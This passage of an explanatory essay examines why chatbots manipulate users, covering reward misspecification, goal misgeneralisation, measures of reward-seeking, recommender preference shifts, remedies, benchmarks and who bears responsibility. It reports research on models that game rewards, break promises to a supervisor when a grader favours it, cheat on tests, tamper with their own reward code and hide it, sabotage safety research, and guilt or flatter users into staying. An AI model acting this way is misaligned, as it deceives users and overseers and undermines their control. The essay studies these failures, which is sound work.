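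Randomly assigning people to different chatbots over several weeks can separate some of these explanations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of this kind by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive, engaging one, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

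The engaging voice did not make people more dependent on the chatbot than text did. At low levels of use, people who heard either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those who heard the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent.

Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. Lonely people may use a chatbot more, or heavy use may make people lonelier. The trial varied the chatbot's voice and the topic of conversation, not how much it flattered people or pressed them to stay, so it can't show whether weeks of manipulation would make people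 come back more often.

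## How does this differ from a model with goals of its own?

When a companion app answers a goodbye with "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the reply alone doesn't show why the app sends it. The company may have built the bot to keep people there longer. It may want satisfied users but have measured satisfaction badly. Or the model may have learned a goal that matches neither the company's wishes nor its metric. The user sees the same message in each case, but the company would need a different fix.

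### Three explanations for one reply

If the company wants engagement, nothing has gone wrong from its point of view. It rewards messages sent after a user says goodbye, so the bot learns to hint at something the user will miss, and people send more messages. The company gets what it asked for through manipulation, even if nobody there chose that method, and better training would only make the bot more effective at it.

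If the company wants satisfied users, the same reward is a mistake. People keep writing when they enjoy a conversation, as managers assumed, but they also write to repeat that they are leaving. Researchers call this reward misspecification, where the reward fails to capture what the designers wanted. In Anthropic's example, an AI earned points for reaching checkpoints in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the same checkpoints endlessly because that scored more than finishing the race. Anthropic counts sycophancy as another example.

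The model can also go wrong when the company gets the reward right. For example, the company might ask users a week after a conversation whether it did them good, and use their answers as the reward. If all the training conversations took place on free evenings, when the good ones were nearly always long, the model would earn about the same reward whether it learned to have good conversations or just to prolong them. A model that learned to prolong them would try to keep a user talking even when the user was late for work, although this would earn a low reward.

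This is goal misgeneralisation. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), it occurs when a policy's behaviour in new conditions "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one". A bot that answered unfamiliar goodbyes with gibberish would also have failed to generalise, but it wouldn't fit this definition because it wouldn't be competently advancing any goal.

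Developers can tell a misspecified reward from a misgeneralised goal by checking what reward the reply would earn. If it scores well, the reward is misspecified. If it scores badly and the bot sends it anyway, the model has learned something other than what the reward measures. The bot may also be copying fiction or following a developer's instructions, and the audit by De Freitas and colleagues could not rule out either explanation.

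### The coin at the end of the level

In the classic demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video games with varied, computer-generated levels. In one game, the agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level because it had learned to run right.

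The reward was correct in every training level, and the levels varied in many ways, but not in the position of the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training helped, because running right and collecting the coin then earn different rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) likewise attributes the failure either to training that is not diverse enough or to a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterwards.

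A little variety in the training levels may not be enough. If the coin lies elsewhere in only 1 level in 100, running right still collects 99% of the coins, so learning to find the coin would barely raise the average reward that training maximises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that minimises the worst regret instead, where regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns in a level and the most it could have earned. Running right has no regret in 99 of the levels and the maximum regret in the other one, so this method concentrates on that level.

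The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In simple grid-world games, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret. For a companion bot, such a method would give extra weight to the rare conversations in which the user really does have to go, provided developers had included some.

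With language models, it is often unclear which failure has occurred. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes, which its developers had not intended. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Shah and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that this was goal misgeneralisation. But if the reward model scored such answers highly, it would be reward misspecification, so outsiders can't tell which failure it was from the answers alone.

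### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the behaviour each explanation predicts from a bot that discourages goodbyes. It separates a model that has learned to prolong conversations from one that seeks approval or reward for its own sake, because the two would react differently to the same changes.

| Explanation | Developers tell the model that the metric has changed | Users can no longer give ratings | The model moves to a new setting | Repair |
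|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company wants engagement | No change before retraining | No change before retraining | The company retrains it to raise engagement there | Change what the company wants or may do |
| The reward is misspecified | No change before retraining | No change before retraining | Old habits may carry over | Correct the reward and retrain |
| The model has learned to prolong conversations | No change before retraining | No change before retraining | It prolongs conversations even where that would earn nothing | Train on cases where long and good conversations differ |
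| The model seeks approval or reward | It does what the new metric favours | Hard to predict | It looks for signs of what counts there | Hard to train away |

Removing the rating button does not by itself change a bot that pleads out of trained habit. Past ratings shaped the habit, and the bot can keep pleading without expecting another rating. Only a model that represents the rating and acts on it has a reason to behave differently immediately.

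The best evidence of what a company wanted is how its managers respond when they learn of the problem. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, which is consistent with a misspecified reward. If a company saw the audit and kept the guilt-laden goodbyes, it would be hard to call them a mistake. But a company may want both satisfied users and the revenue from longer sessions, and may be slow to correct a metric whose errors are profitable.

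The simulations by Williams and colleagues are a clear case of misspecification, because the harmful replies earned high ratings during training. The chatbots need not have had any aim beyond what those ratings reinforced. But a model that has learned to please raters in many situations might do so by working out what the rater wants, and it would behave the same way in training.

### Models that follow the grader

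*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or an automatic test. A model that earns high rewards without representing the grader is not reward-seeking under this definition.

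Researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single RL run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. When one late version was asked for a random odd number, next to stray data implying that a grader rewarded even ones, it answered 4.

A model may suspect that such a cue is a test, so the researchers changed its beliefs by further training instead. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing what the grader rewards, and trained the model to predict their text. In early attempts the documents described only one party's preference, and this failed because models inferred that everyone else shared it. The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards a behaviour and the developer opposes it, and a second copy learns the reverse.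 The measure is

rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

In the most striking test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

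The 87% figure was close to the late version's rate before it had read any of the documents, so they hardly made it less honest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, even though the same documents said that the company's leaders preferred a finished task. A model like this can pass an honesty test because it believes the test rewards honesty.

The tendency to side with the grader on matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, also rose during the run across 14 coding tests. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each copy favoured.

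This evidence comes from one company's training run and covers coding and office tasks. The researchers expect reward-seeking to depend on context. A model might follow simple rules of thumb for pleasing users in ordinary chat, yet reason about graders in tasks that resemble its RL training. Researchers could use the same method on a companion bot by teaching one copy that a quick goodbye earns higher ratings but users like to be asked to stay, and teaching another copy that asking users to stay earns higher ratings but they like a quick goodbye.

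The result may not hold for all models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL. The effect did not appear. The attempt was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 had probably gone through far less RL than o3, so the two findings are compatible. It is still unclear how much RL, and what kind, it takes to make a model follow its grader.

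### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A behaviour can spread in training without the model having any aim. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows a method from population genetics to predict which behaviours RL will make more common. It measures, before RL begins, how common a behaviour is and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. The behaviour's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that it occurs) then change at a rate that depends on this difference in reward.

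For example, a plea that appears in 1% of replies to a goodbye has odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of about −4.6. If each batch of training adds 0.05 to the log-odds, pleas will make up half the replies after about 92 batches, or after 46 with twice the advantage. After fitting one constant on a single run, the Beam researchers predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Their method also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards and, like the calculation above, did so without referring to what the model is trying to do.

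Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

If a run contains 10,000 tasks of a single kind, training can reinforce a trick that suits that kind up to 10,000 times. If the tasks are spread across 1,000 kinds, training can reinforce each specialised trick only about 10 times, but it can still reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards up to 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy mathematical model, where reward-seeking becomes dominant by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough, even when it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety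 this takes.

Varied training is the standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation because it separates the intended goal from its proxies. But a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will score well however varied the training is. Højmark and colleagues point out that training then cannot penalise this strategy. If developers catch such a model misbehaving and train against the misbehaviour, they may only teach it what graders check for.

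A reward-seeker is also hard to predict where no grader exists. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that today's models mostly try to please the grader for its own sake, not to achieve some further goal. A model that has learned that the grader wants alignment may behave well throughout training, but this gives it little guidance in a private conversation that nobody will score.

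A faulty reward can be hard to separate from a faulty goal. Rewarding replies that merely look good is misspecification, and it may also teach a model to pursue whatever looks good to its grader. If it does, correcting the reward will improve how the model behaves when graded, but the model will still have that goal.

### Does gaming one reward lead to other misconduct?

The distinction matters more because, in some experiments, models that learned to game a reward also began to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic uses to train its products. The model learned to cheat, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. It also began to do things that the training had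 never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage safety research.

IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that blatant misconduct almost disappeared when researchers told the model during training that gaming the reward was acceptable. One reading is that a model learns to act as a cheat in general when cheating breaks its instructions, but learns only a technique when it has permission. Højmark and colleagues add that giving permission can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

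They also found that gaming rewards and seeking them go together. A version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a second model shifted far less after similar training. It also explains that neither trait implies the other, because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit without reasoning about rewards, and a reward-seeker can behave well when it believes that good behaviour scores best.

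In an earlier experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on increasingly serious ways to game a reward, starting with flattery, such as agreeing with users' politics, and progressing to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. It tampered with the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in 7 of these it also tried to hide the tampering. A model without this training never tampered with the code in 100,000 trials.

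The rate is low, and the model's training before the final test covered more than flattery, so the experiment doesn't show that training on thumbs-ups leads to sabotage. Cheating on a programming test is also plainly against the rules, whereas praising a user may be what the user asked for. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot trained to give pleasing advice went on to lie about bookings, but both behaviours pleased the same kind of rater. That kind of generalisation is well short of a model working against its developers.

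### Can a system manipulate without intent?

On some accounts, a companion bot can't manipulate anyone unless it intends to. Whether it has that intent depends partly on what intent means for software. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues have proposed a definition that relies on behaviour and makes no claim about consciousness. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if that outcome is part of its reason for acting, so that it would act differently if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

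A user might type "bye, then" but add that they will be around for another hour. A bot that sends its hint to keep people talking should drop it, because the user is already staying. A bot that merely reacts to the word "bye" will send it anyway. Researchers could similarly test whether guilt is the bot's means of keeping people talking or a side effect, by checking whether it stops pleading with people whom guilt drives away.

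By this standard, intent may be fairly common. The simulated recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study polarised partisan users but not the centrist, and the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues reserved harmful encouragement for users who would reward it. Both adapted their influence to whether it would work. But training could have produced each of these adaptations separately, without the system planning anything while interacting with a user. People who think intent requires deliberation will therefore say that such systems only appear to have intent.

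*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests a vocabulary that researchers can use without first deciding whether the model has goals. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions, and its importance depends on how different those actions would be without it. Researchers can then ask which pattern produces the plea and what triggers it.

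Klenk treats manipulation as careless influence, which requires only indifference to the user's reasons, not intent. A bot that has learned only that hints prolong conversations is indifferent in this sense under every explanation in the table. Even someone who finds Klenk's account too broad can accept that a process may manipulate a user without any human or machine intending it, though who is to blame is then a separate question.

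A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of its intent in either direction. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues nearly always explained harmful advice as being good for the user. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% they acted on it without mentioning it. Other models recognised the test. One wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, a choice that could have seemed considerate if it hadn't given the reason.

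Evidence from inside a model can be more direct. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of internal activity in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. Anthropic's researchers also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model had been using that information. Awareness of a grader does not show an intention to influence a person. Showing that would take a similar intervention on how a chatbot represents its user.

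## Can systems be trained on feedback without learning to manipulate?

Developers can change what they reward without knowing what a model intends. Penalising agreement with false beliefs, filtering harmful conversations out of the training data and ranking feeds by what users say they want can each reduce manipulation, though none eliminates it. Researchers have also tried to remove the incentive for systems to influence users, or to collect feedback once people know how things turned out.

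### Predicting how a feed will change its users

A company usually learns how a recommender affects people by releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting these effects before release, using records of what users saw and chose.

The first step is to train a neural network to track users' preferences. The network estimates a user's current preferences, which nobody can observe directly, from their history. A fixed rule then uses this estimate to predict the user's next choice, assuming that people are more likely to pick items they like more. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices people made, so it has to learn how preferences change.

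The researchers then test a new recommender on simulated users. The network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender offers some items, and the simulated user picks one. The researchers add that choice to the history and repeat the process to forecast how the recommender would change the user's tastes.

The forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid having to define bad changes by choosing two "safe shifts" that they trust and penalising departures from them. One safe shift is no change. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw items at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. Each item a user picks gets three scores, based on their current tastes, their original tastes and the tastes they would have had with random items. The recommender trains on the total.

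Suppose a feed has raised someone's liking for conspiracy videos from 0.2 to 0.9, while random items would have left it at 0.3. Their liking for gardening videos is 0.6 in all three cases. A feed that counts only current tastes ranks the conspiracy video higher, by 0.9 to 0.6. If the feed instead adds together the scores for the person's original tastes, their current tastes and the tastes they would have had after seeing random items, the gardening video ranks higher, by 1.8 to 1.4.

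The researchers tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so more profitable, if their tastes moved in certain directions. The table shows the average scores over ten steps.

| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes with random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
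| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items they would originally have considered worthless. The penalty largely prevented this and cut engagement by 30%, which the paper calls a slight loss. The penalised recommender's higher total is weak evidence that users were better off, because it was trained to raise that total.

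Those recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users, but a real platform might have to use the learned model instead. When the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model, the penalty still raised the true total from 3.36 to 15.52, and engagement fell by only 14%. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made that recommender look much less harmful than it was.

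### Who decides which changes are safe?

Random items reflect whatever people have uploaded, so they are not a neutral baseline. On a platform full of angry posts, a random feed would be full of them too. Carroll and colleagues would rather know how a person's tastes would develop if that person could see and digest everything available, but nobody can collect that data. They also accept that their penalty will count against some harmless changes.

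Ashton and Franklin object that the penalty ignores what people want their own preferences to become. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because they feel they are missing out. A feed that gradually changed their taste by showing them good recipes would give them what they want, but it would still be penalised.

Ashton and Franklin argue that these wishes are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. A feed could learn about such wishes by showing users what it has inferred, such as a new taste for 1970s musicals, and letting them correct it.

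However, telling people about an influence may not be enough to protect them from it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that people who recognise manipulative design still report that it influences them. A warning or consent screen is therefore a poor substitute for removing the incentive to manipulate.

### Removing the gain from influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt calculate the reward as though the system's actions could not change the user, so they don't have to decide which changes are good.

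Their simplest example is an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. The researchers instead calculate rewards as if the person always stayed on the short path. Pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way and earns 1 point. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it ignores only its own power to move them.

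For the simulated news service, the researchers scored recommenders by the clicks they would have got if users' tastes had stayed the same, or had developed under random recommendations. They used these scores to choose which recommenders to copy. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, this selection step had revived the incentive to change users. The researchers kept the incentive to win users' loyalty, since recommending well is a fair way to earn it.

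The smaller drift in tastes described earlier came with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. But the ice-cream agent's reward fell by nine-tenths. How much performance a system loses under this method depends on how much of its success came from influencing people, and no company has published that figure for a real product.

Some drift remained, as it did even under random recommendations. The method protects people only if a system's unintended effects on them are mostly harmless, and that is hard to establish in advance. For instance, the posts someone finds most interesting may also radicalise them. The safe-shift penalty covers such side effects because it applies to drift whatever the cause, but it also gives the system an incentive to keep people's tastes from changing.

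Both methods also need a way to estimate what users' tastes would have been otherwise. Experiments on real users generally can't provide this beyond a single step, so developers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions.

### Asking for ratings after the outcome

Another remedy is to collect feedback later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping chatbots. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer has it, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claims that two of them do. This kind of false claim can raise a rating given at the end of the chat, because that rating depends on what the customer expects. If the customer waits until after delivery, the rating depends much more on the television itself.

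Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and would expose people to bad advice, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. A larger language model played the customer, chose what to buy, was shown whether the product met the requirement and then judged the chatbot. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot has less to gain from false claims as long as its claims can't affect the simulated outcome.

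The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained by one of the two methods. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met their needs, then rated the chatbot again and decided whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
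| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the chatbots and might have picked the worse one.

This is the best experimental evidence that a change in feedback can reduce deception with little loss in ratings. But whether a television has 8K resolution is a yes-or-no question, and the researchers told buyers the answer. The effects of stopping a medicine or quarrelling with a sister take longer to appear and are harder to simulate. Collecting ratings later also fails if the person never discovers the mistake, as with the Claude users who gave a thumbs-up after acting on a false belief.

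### Testing chatbots before release

None of these methods guarantees an honest system, so developers also need to test for manipulation before a release. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early test, used 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. It covered 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used other models to judge the replies. The behaviour appeared in 48% of cases on average, with rates of 77% for encouraging a false sense of friendship and 13% for sycophancy. These models are now old, and each test was a single prompt and reply.

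Newer tests use simulated users who push back. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with five user messages each. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review presses the chatbot to help justify manipulated test data. The share of conversations with at least one sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In 94% of failures, the passage the judge cited came after the first reply, so single-reply tests would miss most of them.

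The researchers also measured whether models ignored or distorted what users said about their feelings and circumstances. They then gave the models two versions of standing instructions, one that put accuracy first and one that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows the failure rates for two of the models.

| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|
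| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

A developer who measured only sycophancy would choose the accuracy-first instructions and make the chatbot much colder. The balanced instructions avoid most of this loss of warmth, but the researchers tuned them to their own scoring rules, so they may work less well elsewhere. Pulipaka and colleagues also warn developers not to use their automated judge as a reward, because a model would learn to satisfy the judge instead of becoming more honest.

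The broadest test is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), which ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, covering 809 good and bad behaviours. The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the bad ones in only 53.1%. They differed most in avoiding harm, with rates ranging from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

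The models avoided excessive flattery in 36.7% of tests and avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7%. Each figure comes from about 60 conversations, so 1.7% represents a single conversation. The second category may also be broad enough to include ordinary offers of further help. The simulated users had instructions to keep pressing, and reviewers judged the pressure significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled. The results therefore show how models respond to persistent users, not how often they manipulate people in everyday use.

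### Harm that averages hide

In ImpactBench, models did better overall with simulated teenagers than with simulated adults. But they were 20 percentage points less likely to give teenagers emotional support without signs of encouraging dependence, such as claims of affection. That gap is about six conversations in 30, so it may be due to chance, but even a real gap of this kind would not show in the overall average.

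The problem is worse when a chatbot targets a small group, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Suppose vulnerable users make up 2% of a chatbot's audience, and it manipulates 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. The manipulation rate in a representative sample would be 2.8%, the same as for a chatbot that manipulated all kinds of users 2.8% of the time. Telling the two apart requires separate tests with vulnerable users' traits or stored memories, as described earlier. In FIGS, the chatbot sees only the user's messages.

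Short tests also miss problems that emerge only with longer use, such as dependence that builds up over months. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* quotes a 2025 statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Some failures, however, appear within a few exchanges. In one ImpactBench conversation, Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user pressed it to compare itself with their sister, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

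### What companies promise and what outsiders can check

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The new version has five guiding values, including honesty, care and respect for human agency, and is founded on faithfulness to what people intend. A chatbot that followed it would not flatter people to win ratings. But the document describes intended behaviour and doesn't specify the rewards used in training or the metrics used to choose between two versions. OpenAI also says it doesn't judge success by time spent, whereas Meta named engagement as the goal for its AI characters.

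Outsiders can check what appears on the screen. According to 404 Media, researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, identified 37 manipulative design patterns that apply to chatbots. They criticised OpenAI's reminder to take a break because it offers only two answers, "keep chatting" and "this was helpful". One companion app gives users who want to go the option to "still leave cruelly". The researchers recommend changes that anyone with an account could check for: showing users how much time and money they have spent, letting them switch off a chatbot's social and emotional features, and removing guilt-tripping from default replies to a goodbye.

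A chatbot's behaviour is harder to check because companies add private instructions to their products, which Kran and colleagues say they couldn't test systematically. Such instructions can have a large effect. In the FIGS results, a change of wording cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate from 64.4% to 7.4%. An independent test of a model may therefore be a poor guide to the app that people use. To check what a company optimises, outsiders would need to see which user signals enter the reward, how much each one counts and which results the company uses to decide on a launch.

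### What each remedy costs

Companies have a commercial reason to avoid these remedies if honest systems are less popular. The table shows the losses that researchers have measured.

| Remedy | Tested on | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise departures from safe shifts | Simulated users | 14–30% of engagement |
| Calculate reward as if tastes could not be influenced | Simulated users | No meaningful loss of accuracy |
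| Collect ratings after the outcome | 200 people | 0.05 points on a five-point immediate rating |
| Drop "one more thing" from goodbyes | 1,161 people | About 3 messages and 80 seconds per goodbye |

Reducing flattery may lower users' ratings less than theory suggests. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination. When the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more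 sycophancy over time.

This seems to conflict with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred a chatbot that took their side. But those experiments compared approval with disapproval in personal disputes, where people have more reason to want support. Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a chatbot that was already flattering, and they suggest that current models may be close to the level people like best. Their results are good evidence that companies gain little from adding more flattery, but they don't show what companies would lose by reducing it.

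The loss may also be uneven. Moore and colleagues linked romantic messages and claims of sentience to longer conversations among people who had suffered harm. If those messages caused people to stay, removing them might barely change average use but sharply reduce use among the heaviest users, whose messages contribute most to measures such as Meta's engagement depth.

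## Who is responsible when nobody intended the manipulation?

As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to congratulate people on stopping their medication. Staff chose a mix of rewards, and training produced replies that scored well on it. If people are responsible only for what they intended or could have predicted, perhaps nobody is responsible for those replies. The philosophical argument for this conclusion predates today's chatbots and fits them less well than it first appears. Under EU law, responsibility depends mostly on what a product does to people, and much less on what its maker intended.

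### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that it is unjust to hold people responsible for something they could not control. He held that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine controls how it works, and passes that control to the operator through a manual that explains what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

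Machines that learn upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower use RL to reduce waiting times, and one strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. By then the lift has adapted its own program to the traffic in the building, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Better engineering would not have removed every mistake, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. The programmer gradually loses control to the machine's surroundings, which for a chatbot include the people who rate it. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give such machines up, so he concludes that we must find a moral and legal way to deal with harm for which, on traditional principles, nobody is responsible.

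ChatGPT's flattery looks like a case of this. No engineer wrote an instruction to praise bad decisions in the April 2025 update, and nobody could have found one by reading the model's billions of parameters. But Matthias's hardest case, the lift, keeps learning while people use it, with no separate training phase. Chatbot companies mostly train in batches, and people fully control whether to release each new version. A feed that retrains continually is closer to the lift, although people still choose the weights in its ranking formula.

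Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well does not rule out an error in any particular one. That is a good reason not to blame the manufacturer for failing to foresee one executive's missed meeting, but a weaker reason not to blame anyone for taking the risk. We blame a driver who speeds past a school even though the driver cannot know which child will step into the road.

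The lift's failure was also more predictable than it seems. Suppose that stranding one passenger for 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, saves 2 seconds for each of 1,000 others. The total wait falls by 200 seconds, so a system that minimises the average wait will strand the passenger. The manufacturer can't know which passenger will be stranded, but can work out that the objective allows it and cap the longest wait. The simulated chatbots that harmed 2% of users while average ratings rose had the same kind of flaw.

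Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. That exception may cover most of the chatbot cases people worry about.

### What developers do control

A company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-ups decides how much approval counts. If the chatbot learns to flatter users, the company chose the process that produced the flattery, even though it didn't choose the flattery itself. Carroll and colleagues recount the philosopher Marcia Baron's argument that even a human manipulator need not be aware of intending to manipulate. It is enough to aim at some result and be reckless about how to get it. This describes a company that rewards return visits and never checks why people return, but not one that checks carefully and misses something.

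Developers can also test a model and withdraw it. This reply uses Matthias's own criterion of control, because a company that could not have foreseen a behaviour can still control it once the behaviour is visible. OpenAI restored an earlier version of its model in about a day. The reply is weaker where tests can't detect the harm, as when the simulated chatbots targeted a few vulnerable users and passed the standard tests for sycophancy. In that situation, the decision to examine is the company's choice to release a product without an adequate test. Carroll and colleagues think that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, and that precautions should not wait until researchers can measure manipulation reliably.

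Companies also profit from manipulation. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, points out that companies funded by advertising or data sales have a strong incentive to make chatbots as addictive and manipulative as possible. Profit by itself doesn't make anyone blameworthy, since a pharmacist may earn money from a drug whose side effects nobody has discovered. It is a better reason to make the company pay for the harm, because the company collects the gains from taking the risk and can spread the losses over all its customers, which an injured user cannot do. The responsibility gap, if there is one, mainly concerns blame, since a company can owe people compensation, an explanation and a repair without having done anything blameworthy.

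### How a public failure changes what is foreseeable

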